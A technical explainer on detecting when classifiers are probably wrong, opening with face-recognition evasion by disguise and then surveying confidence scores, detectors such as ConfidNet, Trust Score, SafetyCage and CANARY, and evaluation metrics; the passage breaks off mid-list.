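For misclassification detection, the miss rate is only half the problem. The other half is what the miss looks like from the operator's chair.

Suppose a watchlist camera has a match threshold of 0.4. Without a disguise, a wanted man scores 0.62 against his own record and sets off an alert. A light disguise lowers his score to 0.38, and a thorough one lowers it to 0.15. In both cases the system returns an empty list, as it does for someone who isn't on the watchlist.

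The natural confidence score for such a system is the distance between the similarity score and the threshold. A detector could flag a score of 0.38 because it is close to the threshold. A better disguise could lower the score to 0.15, which is much further from the threshold, so by this measure the wrong answer that the man is not on the list would have higher confidence.

It gets worse with a long list, because the system keeps the highest score from thousands of comparisons. Suppose that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people reaches 0.30, and that the list holds 10,000 names, about the size of Greater Manchester's. The formula for searches then gives

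1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

so 63% of innocent passers-by reach 0.30 against somebody on the list. If the wanted man's disguise takes him well below 0.30 against his own record, his highest score will probably come from some other person's record, just as it does for everyone else. His scores are then spread like a stranger's, and no cut-off on the top score can pick him out.

Officers could recover some of the misses by also checking faces that score too low to trigger an alert. If the alert threshold corresponded to one false match in a billion comparisons, the software would raise about 14 false alerts over the whole trial, assuming the same 10,000 names and the 1.38 million faces that the Western Australian cameras scanned. Checking every face that reached the level of one false match in a million would add about 13,700 faces, or 137 per deployment. That is tedious but possible,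 and it would catch people whose disguise left them just short of an alert, as the face paint often would. Lowering the level to one in 10,000 would mean checking about 870,000 faces, so the software would do little to narrow the search.

| Reviewing faces down to a false match rate of | Faces to review in the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (alerts only) | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 13,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 870,000 |

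A misclassification detector also receives the image, so it could in principle look for signs of disguise instead of relying on the score. The embedding the face system has already computed may not help much. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) collected pictures of 635 people in disguise make-up from the web and found that ordinary face recognition embeddings are poorly suited to detecting it. This is expected, since training teaches a network to ignore make-up. An evader who knows about a separate disguise check can also try to get past it.

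### Impersonation leaves something to check

When an impersonation succeeds at a passport gate, the system has matched the traveller to the passport, and it holds the two pictures it used. A detector can examine the pair before the gate opens, and an officer can compare the pictures if anything looks odd. If the passport's owner later reports it stolen, investigators know which crossing to look at, provided the border agency has kept the images.

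The detector may still miss a skilled impersonator, whose score is above the threshold, perhaps well above, and can be as high as an honest traveller's. But each decision involves a named person and a possible victim, and the gate makes only one such decision per traveller.

If someone successfully impersonates a listed person on a watchlist camera, the system produces an alert, and the police already check alerts. Few people would want to be mistaken for a wanted criminal, except perhaps as a decoy.

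Evasion is mostly self-defeating at a passport gate, because a traveller who doesn't match their own passport is sent to an officer, just like a thief who doesn't look like the passport's owner. Evasion helps only where people are let through when the system finds no match.

Street cameras are one such place, and passport offices are another. An office may search each new application against its existing photographs to find people applying for a second passport under a false name. If an applicant has changed their appearance enough, the search returns no matches and the application goes ahead. However, the office keeps the photograph and can search it again in five years with a better algorithm. The Western Australian cameras kept nothing on unmatched faces, so the police there cannot repeat the search.

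The same difference affects how developers can build a detector. The obvious way is to train it on a system's past mistakes, but police logs contain false alerts and no successful evasions. A detector trained on such a log would learn only from false matches, and it could score very well on a test from the same log without ever having caught an evader. Developers have to stage evasions to get examples of them, as Noyes and Jenkins did with their 26 volunteers and a £50 prize.

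## How can a classifier tell that it is probably wrong?

Successful evasions of a face system are hard to collect, but a developer can easily collect an ordinary image classifier's mistakes by running it on labelled pictures and noting which ones it gets wrong.

The simplest detectors need only the classifier's output probabilities. Others use a second model trained on past decisions or compare the new image with stored examples, and some combine several kinds of information. Confident mistakes, where the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, are the hardest for all of them to detect.

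### Scores from the output probabilities

Suppose a classifier with six classes gives these probabilities for two images:

- Image A: 0.50, 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0, 0
- Image B: 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10

The classifier picks the first class for both images, with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.50. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel established MSP as the baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Wrong answers tend to have a lower MSP than right ones, so it is useful for ranking decisions. But it is misleading as an estimate of the chance of being right, which Hendrycks and Gimpel showed by listing the average MSP of wrong answers.

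By MSP, A and B are equally doubtful. But A is nearly a tie between two classes, while in B one class is well ahead of five weak rivals. Three other scores use this difference:

- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest.
- The entropy measures how widely the probability is spread: H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c). It is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 1.79 if six classes share it equally.
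- DOCTOR, from Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, uses the sum of squared probabilities, g = Σ p(c)². The sum is 1 if one class has all the probability and 1/6 if six classes share it equally.

| Score | Image A | Image B | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.40 | A |
| Entropy | 0.86 | 1.50 | B |
| Sum of squares | 0.455 | 0.30 | B |

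DOCTOR's first rule flags a decision if

1 − g > γ × g

where γ is a cut-off that the operator chooses. The left-hand side is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities would differ. With γ = 2, the rule flags B, since 0.70 is more than 0.60, but not A, since 0.545 is less than 0.91. The second rule flags a decision if

1 − MSP > γ × MSP

which is the same as flagging every MSP below 1/(1 + γ). It therefore ranks decisions exactly as MSP does, and A and B tie again.

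If the six probabilities were accurate, the decisions on images A and B would each be wrong half the time, and their equal MSP scores would be correct. The margin, the entropy and DOCTOR's first rule can improve on MSP only where the probabilities are inaccurate, and the best choice then depends on the kind of inaccuracy. A is the riskier decision if the classifier often confuses class 1 with class 2, and B is riskier if the classifier spreads probability over many classes when an image is unfamiliar.

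Granese and colleagues prove limits on the true probability of error, Pe:

1 − √g − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ 1 − g + Δ

Here Δ depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. If they are exactly right, Δ is 0, and the error probability lies between 0.33 and 0.55 for A and between 0.45 and 0.70 for B. But Δ grows quickly as the probabilities become less accurate. If two classes are actually equally likely and the classifier gives one of them 71%, Δ is already about 0.88, and the limits allow any error probability from 0 to 1. The theorem is a reason to try the rule, but it guarantees very little for an overconfident classifier.

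With only two classes, the four scores always put decisions in the same order, so there is nothing to choose between them.

Other scores use the logits, the raw numbers before softmax, because softmax discards their overall level. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 15, 13 and 11, but the maximum logit and the energy score, ln Σ exp(z), differ between the two cases. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists both among the standard alternatives to MSP, and notes that elaborate methods rarely beat these simple scores at detecting mistakes.

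A detector can also learn which patterns of probabilities go with errors. On handwritten digits, a prediction of 0.9 for 4 and 0.1 for 9 might be more likely to be wrong than one of 0.9 for 4 and 0.1 for 0, although the entropy is identical. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) takes this approach and can assign high uncertainty to a wrong answer with low entropy.

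All these scores are easy to compute and need no stored images. Apart from the energy score and the maximum logit, they need only the classifier's probabilities, so an operator can use them with a supplier's classifier without access to its internals. Their weakness is that two images with the same output always get the same score. If the classifier gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01, the margin and the sum of squares are both about 0.98, whether the 0.99 went to the right class or a wrong one.

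Every score also needs a cut-off, and choosing one requires labelled images. Johnsen and colleagues pick the cut-off with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient. They advise using images that the classifier did not train on, because results on its training images can be too optimistic.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) accepts a cut-off only if a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted images is below the highest rate the operator will tolerate. If that limit is 5% and a developer tests a single cut-off, 59 accepted images without a mistake are enough to be 95% confident that the true error rate is under the limit. But Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, and one of so many could easily look good by luck. Correcting for this raises the requirement to 171 accepted images without a mistake.

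### Training a second model on past decisions

The probability a classifier gives to the correct class would reveal a confident mistake. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, call it the true-class probability (TCP). Suppose a classifier, given a picture of a car, assigns 0.97 to "truck" and 0.02 to "car". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.97, but the TCP is 0.02.

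For a classifier with K classes, two facts follow:

- If the TCP is above 1/2, the decision is right, because no other class can have more.
- If the TCP is below 1/K, the decision is wrong, because the average over all classes is 1/K and some other class must have more.

When the true class probability (TCP) is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the decision may be right or wrong. If image A belongs to the second class, the decision is wrong and its TCP is 0.45. A correct decision can have a lower TCP, such as 0.30 when each of the other five classes has a probability of 0.14. The uncertain range runs from 0.17 to 0.5 with six classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 with a thousand, though Corbière and colleagues found that the TCPs of right and wrong decisions overlapped very little in practice.

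Nobody knows the correct class when the system is in use, so their method, ConfidNet, trains a second network to estimate the TCP. The developer first freezes the classifier. Its second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and ConfidNet passes this through five more layers to produce an estimate ĉ between 0 and 1. Training images come with labels, so the true TCP is available for each of them, and training reduces the average squared difference:

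loss = (1/N) Σ (ĉ_i − TCP_i)²

A second stage also adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers. The original layers stay as they were, so the classifier's decisions do not change.

ConfidNet's main problem is that it has too few mistakes to learn from. One of the classifiers that Corbière and colleagues used was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones, so the training images lacked examples of most of the mistakes it would make in use. Johnsen and colleagues advise using held-out images to train detectors that have parameters of their own. When Corbière and colleagues tried this with a tenth of the data, the results got worse in five of six tests. They think the held-out sets were too small to contain more mistakes than the training sets did. Larger held-out sets would have left less data for training the classifier.

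The choice of target matters too. Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing the TCP by the MSP. This gives every correct decision a target of exactly 1, but image A, if it belongs to the second class, gets 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 despite being wrong. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, who work on recognising ragas in Indian music, add a penalty for wrong decisions:

target = TCP / (MSP + TCP + α)

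The target stays at 1 for correct decisions and is always less than 1/(2(1 + α)) for wrong ones. Image A's target falls to 0.47 with α = 0 and to 0.23 with α = 1.

This cleanly separates right from wrong decisions in the training targets, but it does not make mistakes easier to recognise, because the second network still has to predict the target from the features alone. If α is very large, every wrong decision gets a target near 0, and the method becomes predicting whether a decision is right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues tried that with a different loss function and got weaker results on two datasets.

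Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, object that ConfidNet is itself an ordinary neural network. It can produce an arbitrary score for a strange image, with no sign that the score is unreliable. Their method, RED, keeps the MSP and predicts a correction to it. For each training image, the target c is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the residual is

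r = c − MSP

A statistical method called a Gaussian process then predicts the residual for a new image from the known residuals of similar cases, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. RED counts two cases as similar if both their inputs and their output probabilities are alike. The final score is the MSP plus the predicted residual.

Suppose a new image has an MSP of 0.90, and the ten most similar past images also had 0.90. Eight of those decisions were right, with a residual of +0.10 each, and two were wrong, with a residual of −0.90 each. The average residual is −0.10, so the new image's corrected score is about 0.80. A real Gaussian process would give the closer cases more weight.

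For an image unlike anything in the training data, the predicted residual returns towards zero and the uncertainty rises. Such an image with an MSP of 0.99 would keep a score close to 0.99, and only the higher uncertainty would indicate a problem. Operators using RED should therefore check both numbers. Qiu and Miikkulainen used only the score when they compared RED with other error detectors.

ConfidNet and RED both need labelled images and the classifier's decisions on them, including some mistakes. ConfidNet also needs the classifier's internal features. Either method can miss a confident mistake if the classifier was mostly right about similar images in the method's training data. If the car in the example produces the features of a typical truck, ConfidNet will estimate a high TCP.

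### Comparing an image with earlier cases

A different approach is to check whether the image resembles others that belong to the predicted class. Trust Score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, starts by cleaning the labelled training data. It removes a set fraction of each class, namely the examples in the emptiest surroundings, which may be outliers or have wrong labels. For a new image it then computes

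trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

If the image is at distance 2 from the trucks and 4 from the nearest other class, the score is 2. If it is at distance 4 from the trucks and 2 from the cars, the score is 0.5, and the answer "truck" is suspicious.

Trust Score needs the stored training data and its labels, but it does not need examples of mistakes. It can work without access to the classifier's internals by measuring distances between the raw images. Jiang and colleagues found that distances between internal features generally worked better, especially features from later layers. The method works less well when the features have many dimensions, because distances between points become less informative. Corbière and colleagues point out that finding the nearest neighbours in a large collection also takes a lot of memory and computation.

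Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a low Trust Score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier for the same data. But the best possible classifier also makes mistakes. If someone writes a 4 that looks exactly like a 9, "9" is a reasonable answer even though it is wrong, and Trust Score would not be expected to flag it.

Johnsen and Remonato, in *SafetyCage*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. For each class, they collect the training images that the classifier got right and record the values inside the network, taken just before each neuron's activation function. They summarise these values by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For a new image with internal values z, they use the mean and covariance of the predicted class to compute the Mahalanobis distance:

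U = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single neuron, U is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many, it also accounts for neurons that tend to rise and fall together.

SafetyCage converts U into a p-value, the chance that a correctly classified image of that class would lie at least as far out as this one. It flags the decision if the p-value is below a cut-off such as 0.05. The test can use one layer or combine the p-values of several layers.

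One way to calculate the p-value is to assume that the network's internal values follow a Gaussian distribution. This assumption failed badly for a network that classifies handwritten digits. A cut-off of 0.05 should flag about 5% of correct decisions, but it flagged 23% when applied to values from the last hidden layer. The best cut-off was about 2 in 100 billion, so the p-values no longer had their theoretical meaning. Johnsen and Remonato also tried ranking U among the distances they had recorded for correct decisions, which requires no assumption about the distribution. This method flagged the expected 5%.

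SafetyCage needs access to the network's internals. At least in the Gaussian version, it no longer needs the training images once it has stored each class's mean and covariance. It relies on misclassified images lying at the edge of the predicted class. On a deliberately poor classifier, correct and incorrect decisions overlapped completely, and SafetyCage did no better than guessing.

Its successor, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), also uses the wrong decisions, recording separate distributions of activations for correct and wrong decisions in each class and layer. It then applies SPARDA, a technique from *Principal Differences Analysis* (2015), to combine the activations of a few neurons into a single number, chosen to make the two distributions as different as possible. The Wasserstein distance measures this difference as, roughly, how far one would have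 to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. The method then uses p-values calculated from this number to confirm or reject the classifier's answer.

SPARDACUS can detect a neuron that matters for mistakes even if it hardly affects the overall distance from the class mean, but it needs known mistakes for every class. The digit network in the SafetyCage test got 196 of 10,000 unseen images wrong, or about 20 per digit. A more accurate classifier with a thousand classes would make far fewer mistakes per class.

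Access to a network's internal layers may not improve detection much, either. In the models that Johnsen, Remonato and their co-workers tested, the output layer was the most useful for detecting mistakes, and adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. This weakens the case for methods that rely on internal layers. The output layer already summarises most of what the network has computed about the classes.

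### Combining several scores

The output and the internal features provide different information, so it seems sensible to use both. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) finds an image's nearest training examples in every class and combines the similarities with the classifier's probabilities. A simpler option is logistic regression, which adds up the scores with learned weights and converts the total into an error probability.

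Gogulapati fitted such a combination of MSP, entropy and distance from the centre of the predicted class. Each score enters as the number of standard deviations from its average, and the learned formula is

P(wrong) = sigmoid(−3.146 + 0.767 × MSP + 1.558 × entropy + 0.588 × distance)

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). An image that is average on all three scores has an error probability of about 4%. One standard deviation more distance raises this to about 7%.

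Oddly, a higher MSP raises the error probability in this formula. MSP and entropy carry nearly the same information, so the fit can give one too much weight and use the other to compensate. More importantly, adding the distance made the ranking of errors worse than MSP and entropy achieved without it. The fit had only 76 mistakes to learn from, and logistic regression is designed to give accurate probabilities, not to rank mistakes first.

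### How CANARY adds to MSP

Shin and Kim propose an explanation for why distances often add so little, and they base their detector CANARY (October 2026) on it. A classifier's last layer receives a feature vector φ that represents the image. In ViT-B/16, the main network in their study, φ has 768 numbers. The last layer turns φ into logits, z = Wφ + b. Applying softmax and taking the maximum then reduces the logits to one number, the MSP.

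At any point in a 768-dimensional feature space, maximum softmax probability (MSP) increases fastest in one direction. A small step in any of the 767 independent directions perpendicular to it leaves MSP almost unchanged. Two images can therefore have quite different features and the same MSP.

This shows only that there is room for more information, since most of the level directions may have nothing to do with mistakes. Shin and Kim tested many ways of using the features. Distances in the whole feature space mostly measure how well the image fits its class. MSP already reflects this, because training pushes the classes apart along the directions that the last layer uses. Such a distance, like Gogulapati's distance to the class centre, can therefore perform well by itself and still add almost nothing to MSP.

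The part that did help lay outside the main directions of variation. To isolate it, CANARY runs the training images through the frozen classifier and keeps the ones it gets right. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which their features vary most. CANARY subtracts the average feature vector μ and removes the 512 strongest directions, which form the columns of a matrix V:

r = (I − V Vᵀ)(φ − μ)

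For ViT-B/16, the residual r keeps 256 of the 768 dimensions. These differ from the 767 level directions, which change from image to image. The hillside argument gives a reason to look beyond MSP, but the reason to use this particular residual comes from experiments.

CANARY then checks whether the residual is normal for the predicted class. It measures the distance d from the residual to its 100th nearest neighbor among the stored residuals of correctly classified training images of that class. If the classifier labels a photograph of a wolf "husky", the residual might be normal for an animal photograph but unusual for a husky, so it has to be compared with the residuals of huskies. When Shin and Kim compared images with the whole training set instead, the benefit shrank on one set of difficult natural photographs, and on ViT-B/16 the combination became worse than MSP.

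Using neighbours also avoids having to assume a distribution for the residuals, which caused trouble for SafetyCage. The residuals of ViT-B/16 are close to Gaussian, but those of several other networks have many more extreme values, and no single formula for the distribution fit them all.

The distance and the MSP are on unrelated scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles. It uses correctly classified images from a separate validation set:

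s_r = 1 − (share of these images with a distance of d or less)

If the new image lies further out than 99% of them, s_r is 0.01. A similar calculation turns the MSP into s_m, which is low when the MSP is low by the standards of correct decisions. The last step is a weighted sum of logarithms:

S = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

A low S means the decision is doubtful. The developer chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that best ranks mistakes below correct decisions on the validation images.

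Suppose two images both have s_m = 0.60, which is ordinary. The first also has an ordinary residual, with s_r = 0.50, but the second has a very unusual one, with s_r = 0.01. With w = 0.7, S is −0.57 for the first image and −1.74 for the second. Lowering the first image's s_m from 0.60 to 0.11 would reduce its score by the same amount. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so one very low percentile lowers S considerably even when the other is ordinary.

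With w = 0.95, the same residual has the same effect as a drop from 0.60 to 0.49, which hardly matters. Shin and Kim's best weights ranged from 0.70 for a network with a poor MSP to 0.95 for networks with a good one. CANARY therefore stays close to MSP where MSP already works well, which helps explain why it was almost never worse than MSP in their tests.

CANARY needs access to the feature vector, labelled training images and a labelled validation set. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the stored residuals take about 0.6 gigabytes. CANARY doesn't train a second network and uses the mistakes in the validation set only to choose the number w, so a shortage of mistakes is much less of a problem for it than for ConfidNet or SPARDACUS.

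CANARY can catch a confident mistake if the image differs from the predicted class in some way that does not lower the MSP. It can also flag a correct decision about an unusual image, such as a husky in a strange pose. It misses some confident mistakes, though. If a wolf looks like a husky in every respect that the network represents, its MSP is high and its residual is ordinary, so CANARY accepts the wrong answer. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and suggest adding information from other sources, such as checks on the raw image.

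## How well do these detectors work in tests?

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images and gets 200 of them wrong. A detector flags 190 of the 200 mistakes, but it also flags 30% of the 9,800 correct decisions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Correct decisions | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,130 | 6,870 | 10,000 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 95% of mistakes, but only 190 of the 3,130 flags that staff check, or about 6%, mark a real mistake. The system decides the other 6,870 images by itself, so coverage is 68.7%. Ten of those decisions are wrong, a selective risk of about 0.15%, compared with 2% without the detector.

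Staff have to review about 16.5 images for every mistake they stop. If they always spot the mistake, the detector is worth using when preventing one mistake justifies more than 16.5 reviews. That is likely if the mistake would lead to a wrongful arrest, but unlikely if it would only mislabel a holiday photo.

### Scores for a single threshold

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, the measure that Johnsen and colleagues object to, is 30% here. It does not depend on how often the classifier is wrong, so it is of little use for planning how many staff are needed. If the classifier had got 2,000 images wrong, the same detector would have flagged 1,900 of them along with 2,400 correct decisions, so 44% of its flags would have been real mistakes instead of 6%.

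The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts in the table:

MCC = (caught × left alone − false alarms × missed) / √(flagged × not flagged × wrong × correct)

"Left alone" means the 6,860 correct decisions that the detector did not flag. The MCC is 0.20 for the worked case and 0.53 for the version with 2,000 mistakes, although the detector behaves identically in both. MCC values from classifiers with different error rates are therefore not comparable.

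Johnsen and colleagues tested their SafetyCage framework on handwritten digits, using the SPARDACUS detector, and report a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.48. The classifier was right on 97% of 1,000 unseen images, and the detector flagged 2.61% of the images. These figures imply that the detector caught roughly 14 of about 30 mistakes and wrongly flagged about 12 correct classifications. Selective risk, the error rate on the images left after removing the flagged ones, would then be about 1.6%, down from 3% with no images removed.

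SafetyCage scores much higher on MCC than the detector in the worked case, but it only halves the error rate, while the other detector cuts it by a factor of nearly 14. SafetyCage's high score comes from raising few false alarms. That suits jobs where a missed mistake and a false alarm are about equally harmful, but in most safety uses a missed mistake is far more harmful. The result also comes from one small network and only 30 mistakes. SafetyCage caught 14 of them, so its true detection rate could be from about 30% to 65%.

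### Scores for all thresholds at once

Researchers who compare detectors usually want a score that does not depend on one choice of threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of mistakes caught against the share of correct decisions flagged. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct decision. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

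Results at one threshold give little information about the AUROC. In the worked case, take a random pair of one mistake and one correct decision. The detector flags only the mistake in 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 of pairs, which puts them in the right order. It flags only the correct decision in 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 of pairs, which puts them in the wrong order. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.665 to 0.985.

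The AUROC also leaves out the classifier's accuracy. This matters when a detection method changes the classifier, because a method can raise its own AUROC by causing extra mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found a milder case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). On two sets of small photographs, ConfidNet, the second network that estimates the probability of the correct class, had a better AUROC than a method that averages MSP over many passes through the network, with random parts switched off each time. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so that method left fewer unflagged mistakes overall.

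They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. The curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage, and the AURC is its average height. For a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time, random flagging gives an AURC of 0.02 and perfect ranking gives about 0.0002. The excess AURC (e-AURC) subtracts the perfect ranking's value, so the best possible score is always 0. It is meant to isolate ranking quality, though the classifier's accuracy still influences it.

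Two years later, some of the same researchers argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that the AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident mistakes. Among 10,000 images, a mistake that ranks first in confidence adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle of the ranking. In one of their comparisons, a method with a less accurate classifier and a worse ranking got a better AURC because the other method had made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind those mistakes turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled, as some of NIST's mugshots were.

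Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). For each threshold, it takes the mistakes without a flag as a share of all images, including the ones the system passes on, and averages these shares over all levels of coverage. A mistake at the top of the ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The AUGRC follows directly from the accuracy and the AUROC:

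AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

A classifier with 98% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92 has an AUGRC of 0.0018, or 1.8 unflagged mistakes per 1,000 images on average. A classifier with 90% accuracy has 9.5 per 1,000, despite a better AUROC of 0.95. The ranking of confidence scores also depends on the measure. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

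All these averages include thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that sends 90% of images to staff. An operator who knows roughly what coverage they need would learn more from the part of the risk-coverage curve around that level.

### A baseline that is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on 13 confidence scores that researchers had previously studied in separate fields with separate measures. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image collections, including wildlife camera pictures, tissue slides and house numbers. It includes ordinary test images, images with added blur or noise, new varieties of known classes, and classes absent from the classifier's training data.

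No method from the literature beat the MSP baseline across the full range of tests. Plain MSP, or MSP averaged over repeated passes, was the best or close to the best in every test except those with unknown classes. ConfidNet halved the AURC (lower is better) on tissue slides, from 0.010 to 0.005, but more than doubled it on wildlife pictures, from 0.062 to 0.143.

They also found that many comparisons had been unfair to MSP. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident classifier's top probability then often rounds to exactly 1. Repeating the calculation with 64 bits raised one network's AUROC on small photographs from 0.86 to 0.95. Rounding alone could therefore make a new method appear to beat MSP by nine points.

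Four years later, CANARY does beat MSP, though seldom by much. Shin and Kim tested it on five networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Each network faced 77 altered sets of images: 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. That makes 385 settings. CANARY equalled or beat MSP in 382 of them by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. These are the averages over the 77 sets for three of the networks:

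| Network | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of CANARY | AUGRC of MSP, per 1,000 images | AUGRC of CANARY, per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

Even for EfficientNet-B4, CANARY prevents only two of the 155 unflagged mistakes per 1,000 images. Its 382 wins in 385 settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because 375 of the settings use damaged copies of the same set of photographs, and their results tend to rise and fall together. Still, none of the 19 rival methods was nearly as reliable. Several that did well on some networks fell far below MSP on others, and one that measures distances in the whole feature space did no better than guessing on ViT-B/16.

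CANARY's gains were largest where MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. CANARY raised the average AUROC by 0.0042 on the version where MSP performed worse and by 0.0008 on the other. A developer can therefore estimate whether CANARY is worth adding by measuring MSP's performance on ordinary labelled images.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) tested a score based on whether a decision survives six mild changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation, a little blur and slightly more brightness. The score is high if the classifier keeps its answer and its confidence hardly changes. In 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans, the score did worse than MSP on average in every family of networks. For 16 combinations of an older type of network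 and a dataset, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

A small change usually flips an answer when the top two classes were nearly tied, and the classifier's output already shows how close they were. Among images whose top two classes were equally close, the changes shifted the outputs of right and wrong decisions by about the same amount. The size of the shift predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515.

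The consistency score did help on images with heavy noise, which makes classifiers overconfident. On those images, it beat the margin between the top two logits by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. But a detector trained on other kinds of damage to combine consistency with confidence gained almost nothing (0.002) on noisy images. An operator would need labelled examples of the particular problem in advance, and it might be simpler to use them to retrain the classifier.

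Averaging the classifier's confidence over several shifted and mirrored copies of an image worked better than checking whether its answers for the copies agreed. On 14 networks for small photographs, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. The gain is larger than CANARY's on any network in the table, but each extra copy needs another pass through the network.

### When the gain looks large

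*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, July 2026) reported a much bigger improvement, with an average AUROC of 79.0% compared with 50.5% for MSP. The method treats the activity in successive layers as a signal, extracts its frequencies and other features, and trains a small network to recognise the patterns that go with mistakes.

That average comes from three training runs with different random starting points, which scored 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The 50.0% run was no better than guessing, and a developer would need labelled mistakes to find out whether their own run had failed in the same way.

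The MSP baseline of 50.5% is even harder to believe, and probably means that something went wrong in the test. The classifier was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On the same dataset, Gogulapati measured an MSP AUROC of 92.3% with a classifier of about 93% accuracy, and Jaeger and colleagues got 93.7% at 94%. Against a normal baseline, the best run would be ahead by a few points and the average run well behind. Removing one component of the method, a frequency analysis called the short-time Fourier transform, raised the score from 90.9% to 95.8% in the one run that Arunan used for such checks.

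A larger study provides stronger evidence for looking inside a network. VGGT estimates a scene's shape and the camera positions from photographs. It outputs a confidence score for each point in the scene but none for the camera positions. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) ran it on 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, and its camera estimates were badly wrong for about 35% of them.

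They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal features, to predict these failures, and always tested it on scene categories it had not trained on. The probe reached an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's own confidence and 77.7% for a classifier that used all of VGGT's outputs. On the half of the pairs where VGGT was most confident, the probe scored 90.0% and VGGT's confidence scored 69.9%.

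If a system keeps only the half of the pairs that the probe rates most reliable, 3.8% of them are failures, compared with 12.4% if it uses VGGT's own confidence. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, was 0.096 for the probe, 0.154 for VGGT's confidence and 0.070 for a perfect ranking. The probe therefore reduced the excess over a perfect ranking (e-AURC) from 0.084 to 0.026. When Srinivasan and Nordström shuffled the labels as a control, the probe's performance dropped to chance. With the correct labels, the probe worked about as well on a second model of the same kind.

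This result is consistent with the poor results from internal features in image classifiers, where the output probabilities already contain most of what the features could add. VGGT's training doesn't tie its confidence to the camera positions, so a probe can add more. A face recognition system's similarity score isn't a probability of being right either. That is a reason to try a probe there, but matching faces is too different from VGGT's task to conclude that it would work.

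### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Gogulapati's rule, which accepts a cut-off only if an upper bound on the error rate is low enough, follows a method that Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv described in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The rule has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and the confidence score, and write down the candidate thresholds.
2. Collect new labelled images, called the calibration set, and run the system on them.
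3. For each threshold, count the accepted images and the mistakes among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk.
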